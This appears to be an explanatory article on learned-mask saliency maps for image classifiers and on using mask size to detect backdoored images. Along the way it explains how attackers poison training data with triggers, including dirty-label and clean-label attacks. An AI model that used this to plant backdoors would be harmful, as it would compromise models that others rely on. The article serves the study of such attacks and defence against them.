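# Learned-mask saliency: explaining a model's output with an optimised input mask, and using the mask's size to detect backdoored samples

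## Saliency maps, input masks and backdoored models

A learned mask helps explain a single prediction of an image classifier. It gives every pixel of one image a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with something uninformative. An optimisation procedure searches for the smallest mask that leaves the classifier's output unchanged. The technique grew out of saliency maps, which score each part of an input by its importance to one output of a model. In 2023, a method called Cognitive Distillation introduced another use for the mask, detecting backdoored images. These images contain a planted pattern that a tampered model has learned to associate with a class chosen by the attacker.

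Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a horse with a small black-and-white checkerboard in one corner and returns "airplane". A search for the smallest mask that preserves this output keeps only the checkerboard. What can we conclude from this mask about how the model reaches its answers? And since the checkerboard covers so few pixels, could the mask's size alone be used to detect such images among thousands of ordinary ones, without anyone looking at them?

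### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters that takes an image as a list of pixel values and returns one number per class. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes how each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) notes that many image classifiers split naturally into a long feature extractor followed by a short linear classifier. The feature extractor outputs the deep features, which the linear classifier turns into logits, the raw class scores.

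A final step, the softmax, converts logits z into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

If the logits for airplane, horse and bird are 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Logits of 15, 12 and 11 give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Requiring a mask to reproduce the logits is therefore stricter than requiring it to reproduce the probabilities. Requiring it to match the deep features is stricter still, because equal features always give equal logits, but different features can give equal logits too.

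### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of a class score with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel value changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the image varies.

For a two-pixel image and a linear score S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, the gradient is (3, −0.5). Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.05. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

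S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at I₀

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, built saliency maps from this approximation to rank an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a chosen class. They took the absolute value of each gradient entry and, for colour images, kept the largest value at each pixel. The whole map requires only one backward pass through the network. They used unnormalised class scores. They had preferred these scores in a related experiment, which searched for an image typical of a class, because an optimiser can raise a class's probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

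A gradient describes the effect of very small changes. In the horse example, we want to know the effect of removing the horse entirely, which is a large change and requires a mask.

### Masks and fills

Write x for the image, m for the mask and ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel. The masked image is

x′ = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ fill

where the fill is whatever takes the place of the removed pixels. A colour image usually has one mask value per pixel, shared by the three colour channels. The table below applies one mask to an image of four grey pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white.

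| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image x | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Mask m | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x′ with grey fill (0.5) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0 |
| x′ with black fill (0) | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The mask keeps pixel 1, removes pixel 2, and turns pixel 3 into an even mixture of image and fill. Pixel 4 shows why the choice of fill matters. It is already black, so with a black fill it looks the same whether the mask keeps it or removes it. A search that penalises every pixel kept will therefore always remove it, even if the model depends on that pixel being dark. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Cognitive Distillation, reports this problem with a black fill, where the masks kept the white pixels of a trigger and left out the dark ones.

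Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered three fills: a constant average colour, random noise, and a blurred copy of the image. Their blur differs slightly from the formula above because the mask value sets the width of the blur at each pixel instead of mixing two images. No fill is neutral; for example, a constant colour or noise can create sharp edges that were not in the photograph, and the classifier may react to them.

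### Two measures of a mask

The L1 norm of a mask, written ‖m‖₁, is the sum of its values (in general, of their absolute values, but mask values are never negative). For a mask of zeros and ones it is simply the number of pixels kept. Total variation, written TV(m), measures roughness. In its simplest form it is the sum of the absolute differences between each mask value and its neighbours to the right and below. Here are two masks for a 4×4 image:

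```
Compact        Scattered
0 0 0 0        0 1 0 0
0 1 1 0        0 0 0 1
0 1 1 0        1 0 0 0
0 0 0 0        0 0 1 0
```

Both masks keep four pixels, so both have an L1 norm of 4. The compact mask has eight places where a 1 borders a 0, which gives a total variation of 8. In the scattered mask, each 1 is at an edge of the grid and borders three 0s, which gives a total variation of 12.

A learned mask minimises the sum of three terms: the change in the model's output, the mask's L1 norm times a sparsity weight α, and its total variation (roughness) times a smoothness weight β. If both masks above preserve the output equally well, the sum is 4β lower for the compact one.

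The L1 norm only approximates the number of pixels a mask keeps. A mask with the value 0.25 at all sixteen pixels also has an L1 norm of 4, and its total variation is 0, yet it keeps the entire image faintly visible. The maximum norm also grows with image size, from 1,024 for a 32×32 image to 50,176 for a 224×224 image, so raw norms are not comparable between datasets with different image sizes.

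### How poisoning plants a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves normally unless a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, in which case it outputs the class the attacker chose. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this with a traffic-sign detector that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested the model on ordinary photographs would not have noticed the backdoor.

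An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering the training data, without touching the model's code. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes the standard method. The attacker picks a few natural images at random, puts the trigger on each, changes their labels to the target class and adds them to the training set. One of the paper's examples has a black-and-white pattern in the corner and the label "bird". In the horse example, the training set would contain assorted animals and vehicles with a checkerboard in the corner, all labelled "airplane". Nothing else in those pictures supports the label, so the model learns to associate it with the checkerboard.

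The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that carry the trigger. With 2,500 triggered images in a training set of 50,000 it is 5%. Papers do not all count alike: Dunnett and colleagues divide the poisoned samples by the clean ones, which turns the same 5% into 5.3%. The attack success rate measures whether the backdoor works. For a model f, a trigger function T and a target class t, it is

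Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

where y is the true class of a test image x. The condition leaves out real airplanes, which would mostly receive the label "airplane" with or without a checkerboard. Very small triggers can score very high. Guo, Li and Liu (2021), in *AEVA*, trained a network on poisoned images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 pictures in ten classes. Their trigger was a 4×4 square, at most 1.6% of the image, and the attack success rate was 99.87%.

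Such a square is a patch trigger, which replaces only a small region of the image. A full-image trigger changes pixels everywhere, usually by a little. Examples include blending in a faint picture of Hello Kitty, adding periodic stripes, warping the image's geometry and applying an Instagram filter. A trigger can be identical in every poisoned image or vary between images. Full-image triggers are the obvious difficulty for any detector that relies on small masks, because there is no immediate reason to expect a small mask when the pattern covers the whole image.

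Clean-label attacks keep the correct labels on poisoned images, whatever the shape of the trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) contrasts them with dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker relabels the poisoned images. Wrong labels make poisoned images easier to find. When Turner and colleagues hid 100 mislabelled images among 50,000, a simple classifier trained on 1,024 trusted images ranked about 20 of them among the 300 most suspicious. Correct labels avoid this but make the trigger harder to teach. If the attacker only adds a checkerboard to real airplanes, the model can recognise the airplanes by their shape without learning the checkerboard. In Turner and colleagues' tests, only one class exceeded 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. They overcame this by distorting the images slightly, which made the ordinary features harder to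 learn than the trigger.

According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples. These samples all belong to one class, so the poisoning rate for the whole training set can understate how much of that class is poisoned. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports two rates for clean-label attacks, one for the whole training set and one for the target class. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, a rate of 5% for the whole training set means that half of the target class carries the trigger.

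### Three detection tasks

"Backdoor detection" covers three tasks, and success at one of them is weak evidence about the others.

Finding a poisoned model means deciding whether a given network contains a backdoor. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) considers a buyer, such as a government agency, that acquires a trained model without the right to see the training data. The defender in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) has even less to work with, since they have the model but no images.

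The target class is the class that the trigger makes the model predict. Methods that inspect a trained model often try to detect a backdoor and identify its target class in one procedure. They compute a statistic for every class, and if one class is an extreme outlier, they report a backdoor with that class as the likely target. In Neural Cleanse (2019), the statistic is the size of the smallest patch that makes the model assign other images to the class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis point out that a harmless class with very distinctive features can look like an outlier, and that a weak trigger may fail to make the true target class stand out.

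Finding poisoned samples means picking out the individual images that carry the trigger, either in a training set or among the inputs of a deployed model. Cognitive Distillation uses the mask norm for this task. Current methods for training sets do well on standard benchmarks. SCR, the method of Yang, Huang and colleagues, uses 30 trusted images per class. Averaged over the attacks on each of three datasets, it caught more than 99.5% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. They tested it mainly on attacks with a success rate above 80%, which excluded three of the four clean-label attacks on two of the datasets. When poisoning is rare, even a small false positive rate can mean discarding more clean images than poisoned ones. With 500 poisoned images in a set of 50,000, a rate of 2% would mean discarding 990 clean images.

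A score for each sample is not enough to tell whether the model is poisoned, because even a clean dataset has an image with the smallest mask.

### Reading an AUROC

A detector that scores each image needs a threshold, and its hit rate and false alarm rate both depend on where the defender sets it. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the detector's ranking without a threshold. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored sample as more suspicious than a random clean one, with ties counting as half.

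For example, a detector that treats smaller mask norms as more suspicious might score two backdoored images with norms of 40 and 90, and three clean images with norms of 80, 120 and 200. Of the six possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean image, it orders five correctly. It fails only when the backdoored image has norm 90 and the clean one has norm 80, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83.3%.

Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Below 50%, the detector tends to rank clean samples as more suspicious than backdoored ones. If the detector in the example treated large norms as suspicious, its AUROC would be 16.7%. Reversing the ranking would restore 83.3%, but a defender who has no confirmed backdoored samples cannot tell that this is necessary.

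Such reversals occur in practice. Huang and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures, an older detector that looks for outliers among the deep features. Against a patch trigger on a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it scored 99.73% on the training set and 9.20% on the test set. Averages can also conceal reversals. Against the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the same detector averaged 62.89% on the training set across five network architectures, which looks like a weak but usable signal. It scored above 99% on two of the architectures, but its results were reversed on two others, where it scored 21.41% and 26.54%.

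## From gradient maps to learned masks (2013 to 2017)

Gradient maps and learned masks are both computed by differentiating a class score. A gradient map takes one derivative, with respect to the pixels, while a learned mask takes several hundred with respect to the mask values, each computed on an image altered by the earlier steps. Fong and Vedaldi's objection to gradient maps led them to the learned mask.

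### What a gradient map measures

The linear approximation behind the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues is the first-order Taylor expansion of a class score f around an image x₀:

f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + ∇f(x₀) · (x − x₀)

They interpreted a large entry of the gradient ∇f(x₀) as marking a pixel where a small change strongly affects the score, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

Simonyan and colleagues tested their gradient maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They used the strongest pixels of each map to start a colour-based segmentation, then drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, the error rate was 46.4%. The winning entry reached 29.9%, but it was trained on annotated object locations, while theirs was trained only on class labels. The gradient therefore carries some information about where the object is.

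Fong and Vedaldi objected to interpreting the gradient map as an explanation of the prediction. For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every image. A photograph of a horse and a photograph of a blank wall therefore get the same map, which cannot explain either prediction. The gradient of a deep network does vary with the image, which reduces the problem, but Fong and Vedaldi argued that the problem remains and can explain why gradient maps are so diffuse, with strong responses in regions of no obvious relevance.

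They traced the fault to the displacement x − x₀. The Taylor expansion covers every possible change to the image, including changes unrelated to its content. A saliency map is supposed to show which parts of this image matter, so the relevant changes are those that delete parts of it.

### Differentiating with respect to a mask

If deletion means multiplying the image by a mask, the function to study is f(x₀ ⊙ m), with the image fixed and the mask free to vary. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to the mask value of pixel i is the pixel's own value times the ordinary gradient entry. At m = 1, where the mask keeps everything, this gives

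∂f(x₀ ⊙ m)/∂m = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ x₀

This quantity is known as gradient times input. The two-pixel score from earlier, S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, shows the difference it makes:

| Image (x₁, x₂) | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.9) | (3, −0.5) | (0.3, −0.45) |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (3, −0.5) | (2.7, −0.05) |

The gradient ranks the first pixel higher in both images. But in the first image that pixel is nearly black, and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.3, while deleting the second raises it by 0.45. Gradient times input gives these effects exactly because the model is linear.

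Multiplying by a mask is the same as using a fill of zero. With another fixed fill, the derivative becomes ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x₀ − fill), so any pixel that already matches the fill gets a value of zero, however much the model depends on it. This is the earlier problem of the black pixel under a black fill. A zero pixel is grey rather than black for the many networks that take images with the average colour subtracted.

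### From one derivative to a mask

For a deep network, the derivative at m = 1 still covers only very small changes, so Fong and Vedaldi turned it into the first step of a search. In its bare form, their deletion objective is

minimise over m: α‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Here Φ(x₀; m) is the masked image, f_c is the model's probability for class c, and ‖1 − m‖₁ is the amount deleted. Gradient descent lowers this sum by changing the mask values in small steps, keeping each value between 0 and 1 and recomputing the derivative on the partly deleted image at every step.

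Learned masks generalise the earlier gradient maps. In a linear model, each pixel contributes independently to the output, and the best mask deletes a pixel if its gradient times (input minus fill) exceeds α. This mask is the gradient-times-input map with a threshold at α, and recomputing the gradient adds nothing because it is constant. In a deep network, the gradient changes as pixels are deleted, so each optimisation step takes account of earlier deletions.

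The search can therefore pick up joint effects, which a single derivative misses. Suppose an image contains two regions, either of which is enough for the model to recognise the class:

f = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

When both regions are fully visible, fading one changes nothing while the other remains, so both derivatives are zero and gradient times input is blank in both places. But deleting both regions takes the probability from 1 to 0, and the best deletion mask removes both whenever 2α is less than 1. A search starting from the full image would get stuck because no small step helps. Fong and Vedaldi instead started from the smallest circle in the centre of the image whose blurring achieved 99% of the drop in probability caused by blurring the entire image.

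Mask optimisation is slower than gradient-based methods and does not guarantee a single answer. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, timed several methods on the same graphics card. Mask optimisation with up to 500 steps took 17 seconds to produce a full-resolution map of one image, while two gradient-based methods took less than one second. The search can also settle on a poor solution that no small step improves. In two of their examples, the mask for a yawl (a kind of sailing boat) covered a person, and the mask for an impala covered grass. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted mask optimisation to models that answer questions about images, and still found it hard to make the search converge. They added a penalty that makes the problem easier at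 the start and fades as the search proceeds.

Even a perfect search may have several equally good answers. In the two-region example, the smallest mask that preserves the class could keep either region. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens by dividing each ImageNet validation image into a 7×7 grid and searching for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the model's original confidence. At this coarse resolution, the widest search found only one such set for 79% of images and two for 15%, if the sets could not share any patch. When two sets could share one patch, the proportion of images with only one set fell to 59%.

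### Deletion and preservation

The deletion objective looks for the smallest part of the input whose removal destroys the output. Fong and Vedaldi also defined the reverse, a preservation objective, which looks for the smallest part that is sufficient when everything else is gone:

minimise over m: α‖m‖₁ − f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

Their version rewards a high probability for the class, without requiring it to equal the original one. The mask can therefore make the model more confident than it was on the whole image by removing evidence for rival classes. The learned mask defined earlier rules this out by penalising any change in the output. Preservation masks are still used. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) optimises one to maintain the output of a frozen vision model, and adjusts the limit on how much of the image stays visible during the search.

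For a linear classifier, the deletion and preservation objectives select the same pixels. For deep networks, they can select regions of very different sizes, and published results differ on which region is smaller. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wagner, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) found that deletion generally needed fewer pixels. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows the opposite for a photograph of seals. A small region with part of one seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence, but destroying the prediction required deleting a much larger region.

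Both results make sense if images differ in how their evidence combines. When either of two regions is enough for the model, as with several seals, a deletion mask must remove both, but a preservation mask can keep just one. When the model needs both regions together, so that f = m₁m₂, deleting one is enough, but a preservation mask must keep both. So a small mask can mean different things under the two objectives. For the horse with a checkerboard in the corner, a preservation mask shows how little of the image suffices for "airplane", which Cognitive Distillation later measured. A deletion mask might cover only a few squares of the checkerboard, if damaging part of the pattern is enough to stop it from working.

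### Why the bare objective finds artefacts

With one mask value per pixel, the optimiser has 50,176 values to adjust for a 224×224 image. The bare deletion objective rewards any combination that lowers the probability while deleting little. The mask can do this by removing the object, but also by introducing a subtle pattern that the network happens to be sensitive to. Adversarial examples work in the same way, with an attacker changing an image slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Mask values that vary between 0.96 and 1 and average 0.98 incur the same penalty as deleting 2% of the pixels outright, but they can slightly change most of the image's pixels, and the small effects add up.

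Fong and Vedaldi found such artefacts with GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. In one photograph, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole intact and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky. The classifier no longer recognised either image. Dabkowski and Gal produced a mask that changed a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, yet the classifier stopped recognising the cat.

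Preservation is also vulnerable. When Wagner and colleagues started from an empty image and let the search restore pixels from a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, they could obtain an "explanation" for the class "limousine". They prevented this by allowing a neuron to respond to the masked image only where it had responded to the original, and no more strongly.

Fong and Vedaldi pointed out that an artefact does reveal something true about the network. But it reveals how the network behaves on images it would almost never receive in normal use, and a saliency map is meant to explain its behaviour on ordinary images.

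The choice of fill affects how easily artefacts arise. Blur, Fong and Vedaldi's default, avoids the sharp edges of the other two fills. However, Dabkowski and Gal noted that it removes little from images that are already smooth, such as those of a seashore or mountains.

The blur formula in the 2017 paper multiplies the maximum blur width by m, which would blur the pixels the mask is meant to keep. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, give the width as σ_max(1 − m), which agrees with the convention that m = 1 keeps a pixel.

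### The remedies and the full objective

Fong and Vedaldi added three restrictions to make artefacts harder to find:

- **Jitter.** The search shifts the image by a few random pixels relative to the mask at each step and minimises the average result. A pattern that works only in perfect alignment with the image stops paying off.
- **A low-resolution mask.** The search adjusts a 28×28 grid, then enlarges it to the size of the image and blurs it. This leaves 784 free numbers instead of 50,176.
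- **Total variation.** The roughness penalty discourages intricate patterns.

The full objective is

minimise over m: α‖1 − m‖₁ + β Σᵤ ‖∇m(u)‖ₚᵖ + E_τ[ f_c(Φ(x₀(· − τ); M)) ]

where m is the coarse mask, M is its enlarged version, ∇m(u) contains the differences between cell u and its neighbours, and E_τ is the average over random shifts τ. The exponent p, which the paper writes as β, determines how much more a sharp step costs than a gradual one. The default settings were as follows.

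| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Output to suppress | GoogLeNet's softmax probability for the target class |
| Fill | Gaussian blur with a maximum standard deviation of 10 |
| Sparsity weight α | 0.0001 |
| Smoothness weight β | 0.01 |
| Exponent p | 3 |
| Mask | 28×28, enlarged 8 times, blurred with standard deviation 5 |
| Jitter | 0 to 3 pixels |
| Search | 300 steps of Adam (a variant of gradient descent), learning rate 0.1 |

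At these settings, the penalty for deletion is small. Completely removing one cell of the grid adds 0.0001 to the objective, and removing all 784 adds 0.078, so deleting another cell is worthwhile whenever it lowers the probability by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. The penalty for a sharp edge is much larger. A full step from 1 to 0 between two neighbouring cells adds 0.01, as much as deleting a hundred cells. Spreading the same change over four equal steps adds only 4 × 0.25³ × 0.01, or about 0.0006, so the smoothness term produces masks with soft edges.

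Qi and colleagues tested the effect of the smoothness term, total variation, in their own method, I-GOS, which has a similar objective but chooses each step differently. The deletion score averages the class probability as pixels are removed, starting with those the mask marks as most important, so lower is better. The insertion score averages it as pixels are restored to a blurred image in the same order, so higher is better. At full resolution, dropping total variation barely changed the deletion score (0.034 with the term, 0.031 without it) but reduced the insertion score from 0.525 to 0.371. Artefacts would produce this pattern, since they suppress the class but select pixels that cannot restore it. With a 28×28 mask, the insertion score fell only from 0.570 to 0.518, which suggests that a coarse grid already blocks many artefacts.

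Wagner and colleagues criticised such remedies because they depend on hand-tuned parameters and because a smooth or coarse mask cannot show fine detail. In Fong and Vedaldi's default setup, each grid cell covers 8×8 pixels even before the additional blur, so a single cell is already larger than some backdoor triggers.

### What the masks revealed

Fong and Vedaldi first checked whether the masks had found important regions or only finely tuned patterns. They blurred the masks further, turned them into keep-or-delete maps at various thresholds, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images. The probability fell quickly with all three fills, although they had optimised the masks using only blur. A higher threshold also deletes more of the image, so part of the drop would occur with any mask. Still, the probability fell even after blurring and thresholding had removed the fine structure that an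 artefact depends on.

A second test compared the sizes of the regions that different saliency methods identified. For each map, they drew the tightest box around the strongest responses, blurred the inside of the box and measured the drop in GoogLeNet's probability. They then looked for the smallest box that achieved a given drop. On average, the learned masks needed the smallest boxes for drops of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. The test favoured the learned masks because, unlike the other methods' maps, they had been optimised to minimise nearly the same quantity, with the same blur and the same classifier.

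Each mask corresponds to an actual edit of the image, so anyone can check directly whether the region it marks matters to the model's output. In a photograph of a truck, contrastive excitation backpropagation, a competing method that sends a class-specific signal backwards through the network, highlighted the back bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. The learned mask covered the upper half of the truck, and blurring a box based on that mask lowered the probability sharply.

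The same kind of check exposed an unexpected association between spoons and the class "chocolate sauce". In a photograph of that class, the mask highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each object by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier. They suspected that the training images for this class contained more spoons than jars, and some of those images seemed to support this. The spoon acts much like a checkerboard that leads to "airplane", except that nobody planted it. A mask can reveal such a shortcut but does not show whether an attacker put it there.

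Fong and Vedaldi also used masks to test a hypothesis across many images. They had noticed that faces seemed to matter more than feet in pictures of animals, so they compared the average mask values around annotated eyes and feet in 3,558 images. The eyes had lower values, meaning stronger deletion, in all 76 animal classes. The average ratio of feet values to eye values was 3.82 for tigers but only 1.07 for bison.

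The masks did less well at locating objects. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the strongest point of its map falls on an object of the named class. These are the results on about 20,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. Images count as difficult if they contain at least two classes of object and the target class covers less than a quarter of the picture.

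| Method | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.93% | 17.86% |
| Gradient map | 36.40% | 28.21% |
| Learned mask | 37.49% | 30.64% |
| Blurring one soft-edged circle at a time | 45.41% | 37.45% |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 50.95% | 41.99% |

The masks beat the gradient map by only about one percentage point on the full set, and blurring one circle after another did considerably better. In a separate test of drawing a box around the main object in about 50,000 ImageNet images, the masks had a higher error rate than gradient maps, 43.1% compared with 41.7%, even with the best of three ways of drawing the box.

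Fong and Vedaldi had not expected strong results here, because a deletion mask should highlight the smallest part that matters, or a misleading correlation, and neither need match the whole object. If the spoon drives the prediction, a map that highlights the spoon is a correct explanation but still counts as a miss. Qi and colleagues rejected the pointing game as a measure of explanations for this reason. The test was only partly responsible for the poor scores. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that the masks failed on very small objects, which they attributed to the sparsity and smoothness penalties. They had also changed the settings for both localisation tests, raising α to 0.001, lowering p to 2 and suppressing the five most probable classes together, so their results do not all use the same weights.

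### Recognising adversarial images from their masks

In one 2017 experiment, Fong and Vedaldi used masks to detect anomalous inputs. They created adversarial images with a standard gradient-based attack and computed a mask for each clean and adversarial image, based on the class that the model predicted. The masks for the adversarial images looked abnormal. The researchers trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to distinguish clean from adversarial images using only their masks, with 4,000 examples for training and 1,000 for validation. Its accuracy was 93.6%, far higher than when it was trained on any of the other saliency maps they tried.

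The masks could also partly reverse an attack, because applying a mask to its own adversarial image deletes the region that supports the wrong class. After masking, the model's original prediction ranked first again for 40.64% of 5,000 images and was in the top five for all of them.

The detector was a precursor to the use of masks against backdoors, but it relied on a trained classifier rather than a norm. AlexNet received the whole mask, including its shape and position, so the 93.6% does not show how well the mask's size alone would have worked. Training also required labelled examples of both kinds, but someone searching a dataset for an unknown trigger has no confirmed backdoored images to train on.

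It is also unclear whether an unusually large or an unusually small mask would have indicated an attack. Qi and colleagues later examined a few images altered by a different adversarial attack. The network could often recognise a clean image's class from a small part of it, but almost all of an adversarial image had to be visible before the network gave the wrong answer. For these images, an unusually large preservation mask would have indicated the attack. A patch trigger should instead produce an unusually small one, because the attacker's pattern occupies only a small area.

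### Predicting masks in one pass

Dabkowski and Gal, working at the same time as Fong and Vedaldi, avoided the slow search by training a second network to produce masks. This masking network takes an image and a class, and outputs a mask in a single pass. Its training objective combines preservation and deletion:

minimise: β TV(M) + α mean(M) − log f_c(Φ(x; M)) + λ f_c(Φ(x; 1 − M))^q

The third term rewards a mask that keeps enough for the classifier to recognise the class, and the last one penalises any evidence left outside the mask. The settings were β = 10, α = 0.001, λ = 5 and q = 0.3. These weights are not comparable with Fong and Vedaldi's, because this objective averages the mask values instead of summing them.

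Dabkowski and Gal gave the masking network a false class 30% of the time and rewarded an empty mask in those cases, because a network that always received the correct class ignored it and masked the dominant object in every picture. They also varied the fill at random, using blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the network could not adapt to one fill. They argued that artefacts are harder to produce when one network generates the masks for all images, because it cannot tailor a pattern to each.

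Dabkowski and Gal used 250,000 ImageNet images to train a masking network for each of three classifiers. With GoogLeNet as the classifier, the localisation error was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's optimised masks and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre of the image. The masks were also much sharper. But accurate outlines are weaker evidence about the classifier than they appear, because a masking network can learn to outline whole objects even if the classifier uses only part of each one. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledged that the masking network might have its own biases.

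Phang, Park and Geras (2020) later compared many variants of this approach in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, judging them mainly by localisation. As Dabkowski and Gal had found, combining the preservation and deletion objectives gave the best maps, but training needed far less data than they had used. With ten examples per class, the localisation error rose by only 0.7 percentage points.

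The gain in speed matters for anyone who wants a mask for every image in a dataset. Qi and colleagues measured 17 seconds per image for the optimised mask, so a set of 50,000 photographs would take almost ten days on one graphics card. Dabkowski and Gal's network processed more than 100 images per second, so once trained it would finish the same job in under nine minutes. However, the network has to be retrained for every new classifier, and its masks for a triggered image would depend on how well it handles patterns absent from its training data.

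## Mask size as a constraint and as a backdoor test (2019)

In the 2017 methods, the optimiser balanced a mask's size against the class score and the mask's smoothness, using weights the researcher chose. The size of a finished mask therefore depended on those weights as well as on the model. One work from 2019 instead fixed the size in advance and tested how small it could be before the prediction suffered. Another from that year compared mask sizes between classes to decide whether a model contained a backdoor.

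### Fixing the area

Fong and colleagues objected that the three terms of the earlier objective (output, area and smoothness) are "not commensurate". The terms have no common unit, so different weights produce different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. If one image gets a mask norm of 300 at α = 0.0001 and another gets 200 at α = 0.001, the second image may need fewer pixels, or its mask may be smaller only because the penalty per pixel was ten times larger. Using the same α everywhere does not fully solve the problem. If one network's scores are twice another's, both rank the classes identically, but doubling the scores has the same effect on the search as halving the weights.

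Their alternative is to choose the area first and let the search maximise only the output:

maximise over m: Φ(m ⊗ x), subject to ‖m‖₁ = aN and m being smooth

Here Φ is the class score before the softmax, m ⊗ x is the image with everything outside the mask blurred, N is the number of pixels, and a is the chosen fraction of the image. Doubling the scores no longer changes the best mask, because the mask that maximises Φ also maximises 2Φ.

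The difficulty is to hold the area at its target during gradient descent. Counting the pixels with values close to 1 would require another setting to define "close". Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with a template r_a, which consists of (1 − a)N zeros followed by aN ones:

R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²

For a 16-pixel image and a target of 25%, the template has twelve zeros and four ones. A mask with four ones and twelve zeros matches it exactly, wherever the ones are, so its penalty is 0. The earlier mask with 0.25 at every pixel has the same L1 norm, but its penalty is 12 × 0.25² + 4 × 0.75² = 3, so the search avoids such faint masks.

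This penalty also needs a weight, but its exact value matters little as long as it is large enough to enforce the area. By default, the weight starts at 300 and doubles after one third and again after two thirds of the 1,600 optimisation steps.

To keep the masks smooth without a roughness penalty, Fong and colleagues build each one from a coarser grid. An ordinary blur would smooth the grid but also dilute it, so that a value of 1 surrounded by zeros would end up well below 1. Their max-convolution multiplies the neighbouring values by a bell-shaped kernel with a peak of 1, and takes the largest product instead of the sum:

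m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) · m̄(v)

where m̄ is the unsmoothed mask and k is the kernel. In one dimension, with kernel weights of ¼, ½, ¼ for the blur and ½, 1, ½ for the max-convolution, the results are:

```
Unsmoothed mask     0     0      1     0      0
Ordinary blur       0     0.25   0.5   0.25   0
Max-convolution     0     0.5    1     0.5    0
```

A value of 1 stays at 1, and the mask can never change more steeply than the kernel does. The method uses a softened maximum because a true maximum passes the gradient to only one grid value at a time.

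### The smallest sufficient area

Solving the problem for a series of areas shows how much of the image the model needs. Fong and colleagues define

a* = min{ a : Φ(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀ }

where m_a is the best mask of area a and Φ₀ is a target score, by default the score of the whole image. They call the mask at a* extremal, because no smaller mask reaches the target. In the horse example, if the checkerboard alone restores the full "airplane" score, a* is roughly the area of the checkerboard.

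a* is a size score for a single image, defined without a sparsity weight. Because it is a fraction, it does not grow with the image's resolution as a raw norm does. It still depends on the target score, the blur and the width of the smoothing kernel. Cognitive Distillation later returned to fixed weights, α and β, so its norms are comparable only when those weights are the same.

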